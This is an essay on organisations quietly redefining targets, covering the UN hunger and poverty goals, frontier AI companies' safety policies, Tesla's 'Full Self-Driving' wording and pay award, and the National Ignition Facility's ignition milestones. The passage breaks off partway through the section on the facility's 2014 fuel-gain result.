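# Quiet redefinition of milestones and accountability for AI safety commitments

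## What redefining a target means and how AI safety policies work

Quiet redefinition, or moving the goalposts, happens when an organisation changes what a target means without saying that it has missed or dropped the original target. This matters for AI safety because the companies that build the most capable AI models have published their own rules for how they will test a model for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. The companies are mostly free to rewrite these rules, so the rules' effect depends largely on what the companies do when a rule becomes hard to keep.

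Three other things can look like quiet redefinition from outside. In an open revision, the organisation announces the change and gives the old text, the new text and its reasons, so readers can see what they have lost. In an admitted miss, the organisation keeps the original target and reports that it fell short by the deadline. In a correction, the organisation changes its method of measurement to better capture what the target was always about, as a statistical office might after discovering that its surveys had skipped a region. Corrections cause the most trouble in practice because anyone who wants an easier target has a reason to call the change a correction, and sometimes a change both corrects the measurement and makes the target easier.

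### The parts of a commitment

In November 1996, governments met in Rome at the invitation of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the United Nations agency for food and farming. In the *Rome Declaration on World Food Security*, they pledged to cut the number of undernourished people "to half their present level no later than 2015". This short pledge has most of the parts that a commitment can have.

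| Part | Question it settles | Rome pledge of 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What does one count? | The number of undernourished people |
| Level | How far must it move? | Down by half |
| Baseline | From what starting point? | "Their present level", so 1996 |
| Scope | Where, or for whom? | All countries |
| Deadline | By when? | 2015 |
| Judge | Who checks? | The FAO's Committee on World Food Security |
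| Consequence | What follows a miss? | The declaration names none |

Changing any one of these changes the commitment, but some changes are much easier to see than others. The pledge became known as "halving hunger by 2015", which states only the level and the deadline. An organisation that moved the deadline to 2025 would have to change the slogan, but it could move the baseline without doing so.

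### Halving hunger, three times over

Four years after Rome, in the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Millennium Declaration* (2000), governments resolved "to halve, by the year 2015, the proportion of the world's people" living on less than a dollar a day, and likewise the proportion suffering from hunger. The Rome target had been expressed as a number of people, not a proportion. The declaration gave no baseline year for these two targets. Officials then turned its development promises into a list, the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs), the first of which covers poverty and hunger. The UN published the list in a 2001 road map, which set the baseline at 1990. In its later monitoring, the UN also counted the poor as a share of people in developing countries instead of the world's people.

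If *P* people are poor at the start, halving their number allows *P*/2 people to be poor in 2015. Halving their proportion allows *P*/2 multiplied by the factor by which the population grew over the period. A growing population therefore raises the number of poor people the target allows, and raises it more if the period is longer or the chosen population grows faster.

The philosopher Thomas Pogge (2003), in *The First UN Millennium Development Goal*, took the changes one at a time. By the estimates of the day 1,170 million people were extremely poor in 2000, so halving the number would have left 585 million in 2015. Halving their share of a world population that demographers expected to grow from 6,071 to 7,197 million left 694 million. Starting in 1990, with 1,292 million poor in a world of 5,265 million, left 883 million. Counting only the population of developing countries brought the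 figure to 937 million. The baseline thus did more than the other two changes put together: it added 189 million people, against 109 million for the switch to proportions and 54 million for the narrower population. (A later baseline is not always the softer one. On these data the move from 1996 to 2000 would by itself have tightened the target, because poverty had fallen in between.)

Backdating also let progress already made count towards the promise. Poverty in China fell steeply in the 1990s, so the UN Secretary-General could report in 2002 that East Asia and the Pacific had met the poverty target in 1999, a year before governments adopted it.

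Pogge repeated the calculation twice. *Millions Killed by Clever Dilution of Our Promise* (2010) uses revised World Bank estimates with a higher poverty line, and *The Hunger Games* (2016) uses the FAO's counts of the undernourished.

| Wording | People who could stay extremely poor in 2015 | People who could stay undernourished in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Rome, 1996: halve the number, from 1996 | 828 million | 395 million |
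| Millennium Declaration, 2000: halve the share of world population, from 2000 | 993 million | 492 million |
| First MDG: halve the share of developing countries' population, from 1990 | 1,324 million | 600 million, in developing countries alone |

The hunger column is the fairer comparison because the Rome pledge concerned undernourishment and had no income target. Even there, the ceiling rises by about half. The ceilings are the most people who could remain hungry with the goal still met, so they don't measure how many did. Pogge also attributes about 6 million additional deaths a year to the weaker poverty target. That figure compares the new target with a world in which governments kept the Rome pledge, and it is far from clear that they would have kept it if the wording had not changed.

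The officials who drew up the goals have a serious defense of the 1990 starting year. Jan Vandemoortele, who co-chaired their group, recalls in *The MDG Story* (2011) that rich and developing countries could not agree at the Millennium Summit on how ambitious to be, so they left the period vague on purpose. The group had to choose a starting year, and it chose 1990 because most of the targets came from conferences of the 1990s that had used it, and because such large reductions between 2000 and 2015 looked unrealistic. In *The MDGs*, Vandemoortele adds that most of the targets had assumed another 25 years of progress at the global pace of the 1970s and 1980s, so the numbers were meant for 1990 to 2015. Brookings traces every original target to the declaration in *The Declaration of the Millennium Development Goals*. No one formally withdrew the Rome pledge, either. The officials wrote in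 the road map that their list did not undercut earlier agreements, and governments at the 2009 *World Summit on Food Security* committed themselves to both goals.

The UN did not hide the new baseline, since it printed the year and a reason in a public document. The reason was consistency with the conferences of the 1990s, but one of those, the Rome summit, had used a baseline of 1996. Vandemoortele gave the other reason in an article ten years later, which was that the targets were out of reach from a start in 2000. For child and maternal mortality, governments had clearly promised reductions from "their current rates", which Vandemoortele concedes implies 2000, yet the list used 1990 for those too. The road map's wording of the poverty target also has no restriction to developing countries. Pogge calls all of this surreptitious, which seems too strong for the baseline. But the revision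 was not fully open, because nobody set the old text beside the new and said how many more people the new one would allow to go hungry. As late as 2015, *Arguments over interpretations of the UN's goals for development*, in The Guardian, addressed a reader's complaint that the paper's journalists had missed the change.

### The same facts under both wordings

One way to test a redefined target is to apply the old and new wording to the same facts and see whether the result changes. This is more useful than arguing about motive, which tends to be unproductive. If the result changes, the cause is the new wording, since performance was the same. If it doesn't, the redefinition may still be bad practice, but it has not yet caused a missed target to count as met.

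Pogge applied this test to hunger, using the FAO's older counts. Under the Rome wording, hunger got worse, as the number of undernourished people rose by 17 percent between 1996 and 2010. Under the Millennium Declaration, it barely changed, going from 13.27 percent of humanity in 2000 to 13.30 percent in 2010. Under the MDG wording, the proportion had fallen by 19.6 percent since 1990, about half of what the schedule required.

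The two targets still gave different results at the deadline. In developing regions, the undernourished share of the population fell from 23.3 percent in 1990–92 to 12.9 percent in 2014–16, which the FAO's *State of Food Insecurity in the World in Brief* (2015) describes as a miss "by a small margin". The number of hungry people worldwide fell by only 21.4 percent, far short of half. The results differed most for individual countries. UN News, in *Joint UN report says rate of world hunger dropping amid wider eradication efforts*, reported that 72 of the 129 countries the FAO monitored had met the MDG target and 29 had met the Rome goal, so at least 43 countries met the newer target but not the older one.

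The test is less decisive when the method of measurement changes. In 2012 the FAO adopted a new method for estimating undernourishment and recalculated the earlier years. A 9 percent rise in the number of hungry people in developing regions between 1990–92 and 2010 became a 13 percent fall, which put the world on schedule for the MDG target. The new method also raised the count for 1990, which raised the 2015 ceiling from 600 to 705 million. The FAO explained the method in detail and applied it to the whole series, as it would in an honest correction. Pogge objects that the change came in the 22nd year of a 25-year exercise, when the trend under the old method was already clear. He has also noticed that changes of method in this field regularly make the trend look better, though he says he has made no comprehensive study. He proposes keeping the method fixed until the period ends and introducing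 improvements with the next one. This would leave known errors in the official figures for years, but nobody would have to guess at anyone's motives.

### How a frontier safety policy works

A frontier safety policy is a company's published rules for testing its most capable AI models and for what it will do if they become dangerous. These policies address large-scale dangers, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies had adopted similar policies by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund. A pledge companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul pushed several of them to do so.

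Most of these policies follow the same sequence. The company first tests a model for a dangerous ability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists tests during training, before release and after release. The company then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability that it has said in advance requires stronger protection. Next it makes a determination, a formal decision on whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, the company must apply the safeguards that the policy prescribes or hold the model back. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, a model that reaches the threshold for chemical and biological weapons needs at least the protections the company calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and answers, limits on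 who has access, and security controls.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is the weak point, because tests produce scores but companies mostly write their thresholds in words. Someone has to judge whether the scores meet the written description. METR notes that xAI and Magic, unlike most companies, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument but may measure the wrong thing. With a verbal threshold, a company can get the effect of a redefinition without changing the text, by reading it more narrowly than before, and it may well be tempted to. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself faulted its earlier policy for giving it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since a crossing would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

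The company also writes the policy, chooses the tests, judges the results and amends the text. Anthropic does have some checks on this process. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and a third party reviews each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. Since February 2026 the policy has also required a periodic Risk Report on the overall danger from the company's models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report if the decision to go ahead relies partly on the argument that the company's models add little to existing risks. The company must get the report independently reviewed only if a model passes a very high capability threshold and the company has cut a significant amount from the published version. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic will for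 now be "grading its own homework". Outside reviewers do sometimes examine the company's work. METR has published reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 and of part of the February 2026 Risk Report. Such reviews are useful because the reviewer can disagree in public, but the company still makes the decision.

AI safety policies are designed to be amended. METR lists a plan for periodic updates among the policies' common elements, and Anthropic's policy went through versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 before version 3.0, a much larger rewrite. Williams and Freund welcome such changes, arguing that nobody yet knows how to write these policies well and that the models keep changing. Not every new version is a broken promise, but a revision can have a version number and a date without being open.

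An AI safety policy contains all seven parts of a commitment, and a company can change any of them. The quantity is the ability being tested, and the level is the threshold for that ability. The baseline may be the risk that other companies' models already pose, in which case a rival's carelessness makes the standard easier to meet. The scope may cover only the models a company sells, or also those it uses internally. The deadline is usually an event, such as a model's release, by which the safeguards must be ready. The judge is the company itself, and the consequence is a safeguard or a delay.

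The old-and-new-wording test takes more care to apply to such a policy than to hunger. Most of the facts come from the company's own system cards (the reports it publishes on a model's abilities and safeguards). A change in the model tests can alter those facts, much as the FAO's new method did. A company may also leave a threshold unchanged but weaken what it must do when a model crosses it. The comparison should therefore be based on required actions, by checking whether, on a given date and with the test results then available, the old text would have obliged the company to add a safeguard or hold a model back when the new text did not.

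## Tesla and the meaning of "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla has sold a product called Full Self-Driving (FSD) since 2016. At first the name meant a car that would one day drive itself with nobody watching. The version customers can buy today is a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise at all times. Tesla changed the meaning in small steps over several years, without announcing that it had dropped the original promise. But the company has not abandoned autonomy altogether, since it now also runs taxis with nobody at the wheel.

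### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout and take over at any moment. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car drives without human supervision under specified conditions, such as within one city or in good weather, and must bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere a human could.

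The levels describe who is responsible for watching, not how well the car drives. A Level 2 car could go a thousand miles without needing help and still be Level 2, because somebody had to be ready to help the whole way. Landymore notes in *Tesla Admits That Its Cars May Never Fully Drive Themselves* that the version of FSD in customers' cars is Level 2.

### The promise in its dated wordings

| Date | Tesla's wording | Who would have to watch the road |
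|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | "All Tesla Cars Being Produced Now Have Full Self-Driving Hardware" | Eventually, nobody |
| 2024 | "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" | The driver |
| September 2025 | A system with "autonomous or similar functionality" | Not specified |
| October 2025 | Every Tesla delivered today is "designed for autonomy" | Not specified |

The 2016 statement was about hardware. Tesla admitted that the software was unfinished, but buyers could expect to receive it over the air, without needing new sensors or computers. The company charged up to $15,000 for the package on that understanding. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) on the road the following year. According to Electrek's *Tesla changes meaning of 'Full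 Self-Driving', gives up on promise of autonomy*, Musk has forecast every year since 2018 that unsupervised driving would arrive by the end of that year.

These forecasts were wrong, but they did not redefine the goal. As long as Musk kept repeating them, only the deadline changed, and anyone who remembered the previous deadline could see that it had.

Adding the word "Supervised" changed what Tesla was selling. Together with fine print stating that the system does not make the car autonomous, it gave new customers a much more accurate description, which was an overdue correction. People who had bought the package earlier had paid for something else, and they could not tell from the new label whether they would ever get it.

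Tesla's 2016 computer turned out to be too weak for full self-driving, so the company gave FSD buyers a newer one, HW3, for free. It charged FSD subscribers $1,000 for the same upgrade, although it had sold their cars as already having the necessary hardware. HW3 then proved too weak as well. In January 2025 Musk said Tesla would have to replace it for customers who had bought FSD. Electrek reported that by that autumn Tesla had confirmed that no car it built between 2016 and 2023 had the right hardware, and that the company still had no concrete plan for replacing it.

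Tesla wrote in its October 2025 shareholder letter that every vehicle it delivers today is "designed for autonomy". In Electrek's *Tesla changes 'all cars have self-driving hardware' wording as HW3 lawsuits loom*, Jameson Dow argues that this promises less than the 2016 statement while sounding much the same, and notes that Tesla also deleted the original blog post. One sentence in a letter to investors is thin evidence of a change in policy, and the deletion seems more telling. Still, the 2025 wording is weaker, because it would remain true of a car that turned out to need a new computer before it could drive itself, while the 2016 wording would be false of that car.

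### What counts as an FSD subscription

Tesla's most precise published definition of FSD is in a pay contract. In September 2025 the board granted Musk an award of about 424 million shares, worth up to $1 trillion if the company meets every target. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, contains the full text. One of the award's twelve operational milestones is "10 Million Active FSD Subscriptions", and the contract defines FSD as an advanced driving system that can handle transport tasks with "autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions".

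A system that needs constant supervision could satisfy this definition because it includes the words "or similar". On any ordinary reading, a Level 2 system that steers through city traffic while its driver watches has functionality similar to an autonomous car's. The limit to specified conditions does not settle the question, since Level 4 systems have that limit too. The definition includes no SAE level and no requirement about who watches the road. It applies "regardless of the marketing name used", so adding "Supervised" to the name makes no difference.

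The counting rules don't exclude a supervised system either, because they don't require the car to have driven itself. The milestone requires a daily average of at least ten million subscriptions over three consecutive months. One-time purchases count, free trials do not, and a user with two subscriptions counts twice.

Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to FSD (Supervised) at the end of September 2026, 67 percent more than a year earlier, according to a Chinese-language report on its results by 苏 (2026), *特斯拉加速切割"旧故事"，马斯克回应"FSD入华"*. All of them could plausibly count under the award's definition, but none would count under the 2016 meaning, because every subscriber still has to watch the road. At that growth rate, the total would pass ten million in early 2030, more than five years before the award expires, though growth will probably slow because Tesla has delivered only a little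 over ten million cars in its history. But the share of new North American cars that come with a subscription rose almost 20 percentage points in one quarter, to more than 75 percent.

Fred Lambert warned in Electrek in September 2025 that Tesla could reach the milestone by cutting the price of FSD and removing Autopilot, its free basic driver-assistance package, to give customers a stronger reason to subscribe. Tesla did stop offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada in January 2026. The pay award may not have been the motive, because California's regulator had just ruled against the Autopilot name. Whatever the motive, the number of subscriptions can rise for reasons unrelated to whether the car can drive itself.

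The board, or a committee it appoints, decides whether Tesla has met a milestone. It must act in good faith and consistently with the award's objectives, which gives it some room to refuse to count a supervised system and just as much room to count one. At least one reporter already assumes a supervised system will count. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* describes the target as ten million subscriptions to the supervised version.

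### The rest of the award

Critics of the definition tend to quote it without the rest of the contract, under which subscriptions alone earn Musk nothing. The award has twelve equal parts. For the first, Tesla must meet any one operational milestone, and its market value must average at least $2 trillion over both six months and thirty days. Each further part requires a higher market value and one more milestone, up to $8.5 trillion and all twelve milestones for the last.

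Another milestone is one million robotaxis in commercial operation, the same number that Musk had forecast for 2020. Its definition is much stricter than the one for subscriptions. A robotaxi must offer rides "without a human driver in the vehicle", so a customer's car with an attentive owner at the wheel cannot count. Tesla's lawyers were clearly able to write a test for driverless operation. A defender could say that the two milestones deliberately measure different things, since subscriptions show whether people will pay for the software and robotaxis show whether it can drive alone. Shareholders could also read the text before they voted, and about 77 percent of the votes were in favor.

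This is a reasonable defense of the award as a pay contract, but it doesn't explain why the board used the name FSD, which Tesla had sold for years as a promise of autonomy, for a target that a supervised product could meet. Musk could also miss the strict robotaxi target and still earn eleven of the award's twelve parts, provided that Tesla met every other target. Those include adjusted profits of $400 billion in each of three separate years, though, and it is difficult to see how Tesla could earn that much without getting driverless cars to work.

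The contract also lets Musk earn parts of the award on market value alone, from September 2028, if something outside Tesla's control, such as a law or even government inaction, seriously hinders one of the new product goals. This exception covers FSD, robotaxis and robots, but not the target for total cars delivered. A regulator that refused to allow unsupervised driving could therefore release Musk from the requirement to achieve it. Tesla wrote the exception into the contract in advance and published it, so it is not a quiet redefinition, but it does make the headline milestones less firm than they look.

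### How many Teslas drive with nobody supervising

None of the cars Tesla has sold to ordinary customers drive themselves without supervision. The driverless cars are all in Tesla's own taxi service. On the October 2026 earnings call, executives said they expected to open unsupervised FSD to some owners around the middle of 2027 (郭, 2026, *特斯拉利润暴跌4成！马斯克也坐不住了，连放七大招*).

That service began in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with ten or twelve Model Y cars, each with a Tesla employee monitoring it from the front passenger seat. Because this person was not in the driver's seat, the cars fell into a higher class of automation for federal crash reports, according to ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble*, although a human was still watching. It is also unclear whether a monitor who can reach some of the controls would be a "human driver" under the pay award. The question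 matters less now, because Tesla has removed most of its monitors. By August 2026 the Austin cars appeared to be running without any, according to Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026).

In September Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Sources differ widely on how many driverless cars are now in service, mostly because they count different things.

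| Measure | Count | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All Teslas on Texas's register of driverless vehicles, 17 November 2026 | 1,507 | A registered car may not be carrying passengers |
| Cybercabs on the register, late November | 1,107 | The same |
| Cybercabs that riders have logged, late November | 518 | Misses cars that nobody reported, and leaves out the Model Y |
| Tesla's whole robotaxi fleet, early December | Over 1,300 | May include cars that still have a monitor |

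The November 17 count is from IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), and the two Cybercab counts are from Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026). Kothari takes the last figure from Robotaxi Tracker, a site that combines public data with riders' sightings. Sightings can be very inaccurate. Lambert's *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (2026) reported only eight active Tesla robotaxis in Austin over seven days in September. Less than a month later, Tesla reported 438,000 driverless miles there in a single week, which would be far more than eight cars could drive.

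Mileage gives a rough check on the number of cars running without a monitor. In their best week up to mid-October, Tesla's cars drove 558,000 miles without one across all the company's cities. At an assumed 150 miles per car per day, that would take about 530 cars, and Tesla has registered several hundred more since. The most likely total for early December is between several hundred and 1,300. Even 1,300 is about 0.13 percent of the million that the pay award requires.

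The safety record is harder to judge. In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI told investors that the cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, 2026). Tesla decided what counted as notable. Earlier, while most of the cars still had monitors, the company had reported 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles. EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) compares this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers. That comparison is unfair to Tesla, because companies must report many minor bumps that human drivers would not report to the police.

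### What regulators, courts and buyers did

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, brought the most direct challenge to Tesla's wording. In 2022 it accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that both names were misleading. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days, but the DMV gave the company time to change its marketing first. In February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using the word "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state and would face no suspension. Tesla has sued to overturn the finding.

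The case took more than three years and mainly changed Tesla's wording. Tesla kept the name Full Self-Driving, with "(Supervised)" after it. The DMV largely did its job of stopping misleading advertising, but nobody who had bought FSD under the old description got a refund or a new computer as a result.

Those buyers have had to go to court themselves. In August 2025 a federal judge in California allowed some of them to sue as a group over Tesla's claim that their cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. By October 2025 Electrek was also reporting class actions in China and Australia, and said Tesla's total liability could run to billions of dollars. Landymore reports that Tesla's lawyers have conceded that the company did not deliver self-driving, but argue that this isn't necessarily fraud. They have a point, since a company can sincerely promise something and then fail to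 build it. The hardware claim is harder to defend this way, because it described cars Tesla was already making.

These lawsuits give Tesla good reason to word its promises more carefully. The new wording protects it against claims from future buyers but doesn't change what it told earlier ones. The old text is still in court files and news archives, though Tesla deleted it from its website.

Federal regulators have focused more on how Tesla's cars behave than on what the company calls them. Fortune (2025) reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration contacted Tesla the day after the Austin launch, when passengers' videos showed robotaxis driving erratically. In autumn 2026 the agency sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards, but neither step addressed what FSD means.

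### Waymo drops the word

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also changed its wording, but openly. In January 2021, its post *Why you'll hear us saying fully autonomous driving tech from now on* announced that the company would use "fully autonomous" instead of "self-driving". Without naming Tesla, the post explained that some carmakers were calling driver-assistance systems self-driving, and that customers who believed them might take their hands off the wheel when they shouldn't.

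Waymo made this revision openly, but it was an easy one to make. The company was replacing a word that a competitor had devalued with one that made its own product sound better, and it did not have to lower any target. The announcement mainly shows how little effort it takes to tell people that a term has changed. Tesla could have published a similar post in 2024 that included what earlier buyers should now expect, though telling them would have been expensive.

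Waymo's service matches the new term fairly well. It operates at Level 4, in limited areas and with nobody at the wheel, and it averaged 3.9 million miles a week with only passengers on board in the second quarter of 2026. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) puts its total since 2020 at 271.3 million miles. When Musk declared in October that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest", the evidence was a chart that covered only Austin. It compared Tesla's best week, 438,000 miles, with Waymo's weekly average for April to June, 406,000. Nationally, Waymo was driving about seven times as far as Tesla. Tesla is growing quickly and may well catch up, but the chart showed it ahead because of the city and dates chosen.

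### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, has tried to make it hard to reinterpret his own forecasts later. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. Most name a specific event and a year before which it would not happen. Every January since, he has reprinted the original wording and marked which predictions have come true, which have failed and which are still open. He plans to continue until 2050.

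Brooks predicted in 2018 that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. Waymo's passengers already choose where to get in and out, so he appears to have been wrong by several years. Brooks has replied in later scorecards that the meaning of "self-driving" has changed. He says that in 2018 it meant a car needed no further human input once it had a destination, whereas today's services have remote staff who watch the cars and sometimes step in to help.

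Waymo says its remote staff give advice when a car is unsure, and that the car stays in control and can reject the advice. If so, it is hard to call them drivers. Brooks's prediction also stated no condition about remote help, so ruling out a service for using it adds a requirement after the event, even if he had it in mind all along. Tesla's pay award does cover remote driving, in Musk's favor. It excludes only a human driver "in the vehicle", so a car that somebody was steering from an office could still count as a robotaxi. Brooks's scorecard did not prevent the dispute, but readers who think he graded himself too generously can compare the 2018 sentence with the grade and regrade it themselves.

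## Fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is a giant laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, and its goal is fusion ignition. In 1997, an outside committee wrote down what would count as ignition. The laboratory missed its 2012 deadline and admitted it. It later announced two lesser results that a casual reader could have mistaken for ignition, but when it became the first to achieve ignition, in December 2022, the result met the 1997 definition.

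### How laser fusion works

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. NIF uses deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because they fuse at the lowest temperature. A frozen layer of this fuel lines a capsule about 2 millimeters across, which sits inside a metal cylinder about a centimeter long. The laser's 192 beams enter through holes in the cylinder's ends and heat its walls, which give off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the capsule's outer surface, and the recoil drives the rest inward at about 400 kilometers a second. At the center the fuel becomes hot and dense enough to fuse.

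Each reaction produces a neutron, which usually escapes, and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which usually stays and heats the fuel. If this self-heating exceeds the losses from radiation, conduction and expansion, the temperature rises faster and faster, and the burn spreads into the colder fuel around the center. Physicists call this condition the Lawson criterion. The burn lasts about a tenth of a billionth of a second before the capsule blows apart.

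NIF's main purpose is weapons research. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, wanted a way to study thermonuclear burn in a laboratory.

### Three ratios for one shot

Most of the energy drawn from the power grid is lost before it reaches the fuel, so the ratio of fusion yield to input energy varies greatly depending on where the input is measured. On 8 August 2021, a NIF shot released 1.37 megajoules (MJ) of fusion energy.

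| Ratio | Energy in | Fusion energy out ÷ energy in |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel gain | About 0.018 MJ of mechanical energy delivered to the fuel | 75.6 |
| Target gain | 1.92 MJ of laser light delivered to the target | 0.72 |
| Grid ratio | Roughly 300 MJ of electricity | About 0.005 |

*Lawson Criterion for Ignition Exceeded in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, Acree, Adams and colleagues, 2022) is the source of the two gains. The electricity figure is the usual round estimate for a NIF shot. Fuel gain measures how well the fuel burned after the implosion compressed it. Target gain also counts the energy lost in turning laser light into an implosion, and the grid ratio adds the inefficiency of the laser itself. Researchers also use capsule gain, which divides the fusion energy by the X-ray energy the capsule absorbs and was 5.8 for this shot. All of these are legitimate measurements,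 but the largest is about 16,000 times the smallest, so "more energy out than in" means very little unless the writer states where the input energy was measured.

### The 1997 definition

The National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, reviewed the plans for NIF before construction began. Its *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997) noted that fusion researchers did not agree on what ignition meant, so the committee adopted a working definition: a target gain greater than 1. Livermore predicted that the yield would climb from almost nothing to a gain of about 6 over a small range of laser energy. Because the predicted rise is so steep, the exact threshold makes little difference to the design, and a gain of 1 is easy to check.

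The committee also identified two lower points on the same curve. At a gain of about 0.1, alpha particles would double the temperature at the center, and at about 0.3 the burn would begin to spread into the colder fuel. Many physicists would call that spread ignition, but the committee set its threshold higher. In the summary published by the National Academies, the committee judged ignition "likely, but not guaranteed".

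The physicists' definition of ignition and the council's were both in circulation before NIF fired its first ignition shot, so the physicists' definition was not invented later to rescue the project. *The Development of Indirect Drive ICF*, a set of Livermore slides from 2007, defines ignition as the point at which alpha particles sustain the burn with no further input of energy, and also mentions the council's definition.

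### The campaign that missed

The laboratory and its partners ran the National Ignition Campaign from 2005 until 30 September 2012. Their plan used the stricter definition. *Inertial Fusion in NNSA* (Quintenz, 2012) lists the last of the plan's seven key milestones as "Produce Gain of 1" by the final quarter of fiscal year 2012. In April 2010, *Nuclear Weapons*, a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had relayed independent experts' doubts and called success at the first attempt unlikely. It also criticized Livermore for taking four years to set up an external review committee that might still not be able to speak freely.

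The best shots of the campaign produced about 2.5 kilojoules, less than 0.2 percent of the laser energy. In Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* (2012), Donald Cook of the NNSA conceded that the campaign had reached neither ignition nor an earlier milestone for alpha heating. According to the same article, the researchers were one order of magnitude from their goal. That fits the ignition threshold factor, a composite score of implosion quality that had risen from under 0.001 to just over 0.1. Measured by energy, they were short by a factor of several hundred. Both figures can be right because yield rises steeply near ignition, but the goal promised in the plan was an energy yield.

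The score also depended on which milestones one counted. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Campaign Program Completion Report* (2012) lists 84 of 86 milestones as met, or 98 percent. Quintenz, who ran the fusion program at the NNSA, counted five of the seven key milestones as met, or 71 percent. Both documents name the same two missed milestones.

The formal criteria in the completion report required the partners to "design and execute" the experiments but not to achieve ignition, so the campaign could be complete without it. The report also discloses in a footnote that, in the campaign's final year, the NNSA approved moving a 5 MJ milestone, and with it the development of a working ignition platform, outside the campaign's scope. The campaign would certainly have missed that milestone too. The main text states that the partners accomplished all other objectives,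 but this is true only of the objectives still in scope. Although the footnote disclosed the change, this was the closest the campaign came to quiet redefinition.

Cook also told Physics Today that "ignition was never the endgame" and that the goal was to maintain the weapons stockpile. This claim has some basis, although it sounds like an excuse made up after the failure. The 1997 committee had already described weapons research as NIF's foremost mission and expected useful results even without ignition. But about 80 percent of NIF's time in the two years before Cook's statement had gone to ignition experiments, and two months after it Quintenz was still calling ignition the program's principal goal.

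### What the NNSA told Congress

Congressional committees had required a report by 30 November 2012 on the barriers to ignition, the plan for reassessing the program and the NNSA administrator's best judgment of whether NIF could succeed. The NNSA answered that it was too early to say. *Report defines new path for NIF* (2012) recounts that the agency told Congress the fuel was reaching half the pressure the models required, and that yields were three to ten times too low to start the process that leads to ignition. The agency blamed an "inadequate understanding of key physics issues". It planned to use only 40 percent of NIF's shots in 2013 for ignition.

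The NNSA gave itself three years, but Physics Today's *US government sets plan for National Ignition Facility* (2012) pointed out that this was the time allowed for finding out whether ignition was possible, not for achieving it. A later plan, which the American Institute of Physics covered in 2016, aimed to "determine the efficacy of reaching ignition on NIF" by 2020. Such a target is much easier to meet, since "no" would be an acceptable answer. Still, the NNSA revised its goal openly. Congress knew what the old goal had been and that the laboratory had missed it, and the NNSA had written in its own newsletter, in a passage reproduced by Moses (2012), that its goal of ignition by 2012 "was not accomplished".

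Before the ignition deadline expired, a review panel chaired by Alvin Trivelpiece, a retired director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued that deadlines for discovery science are often unrealistic, according to Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone*. The panel was probably right, and its argument is a good reason to keep funding research after a missed deadline. But the miss should still be recorded, and the panel did not suggest otherwise.

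### Fuel gain in 2014 and a partial success in 2021

The next announcement used the most generous ratio. *The achievement of fuel gain exceeding unity* (2014), published in Nature, reported shots that released more fusion energy than the fuel had absorbed. Only about 20 kilojoules of NIF's 1.9 MJ normally reaches the fuel as kinetic energy, so a fuel gain of 1 corresponds to a target gain of about 0.01. The physics was still important because alpha particles were now heating the fuel significantly, which they had not done in 2012. The paper's title includes the ratio, but Popular Science's headline, *National Ignition Facility Announces Record Amount Of Fusion Energy*, omits it.

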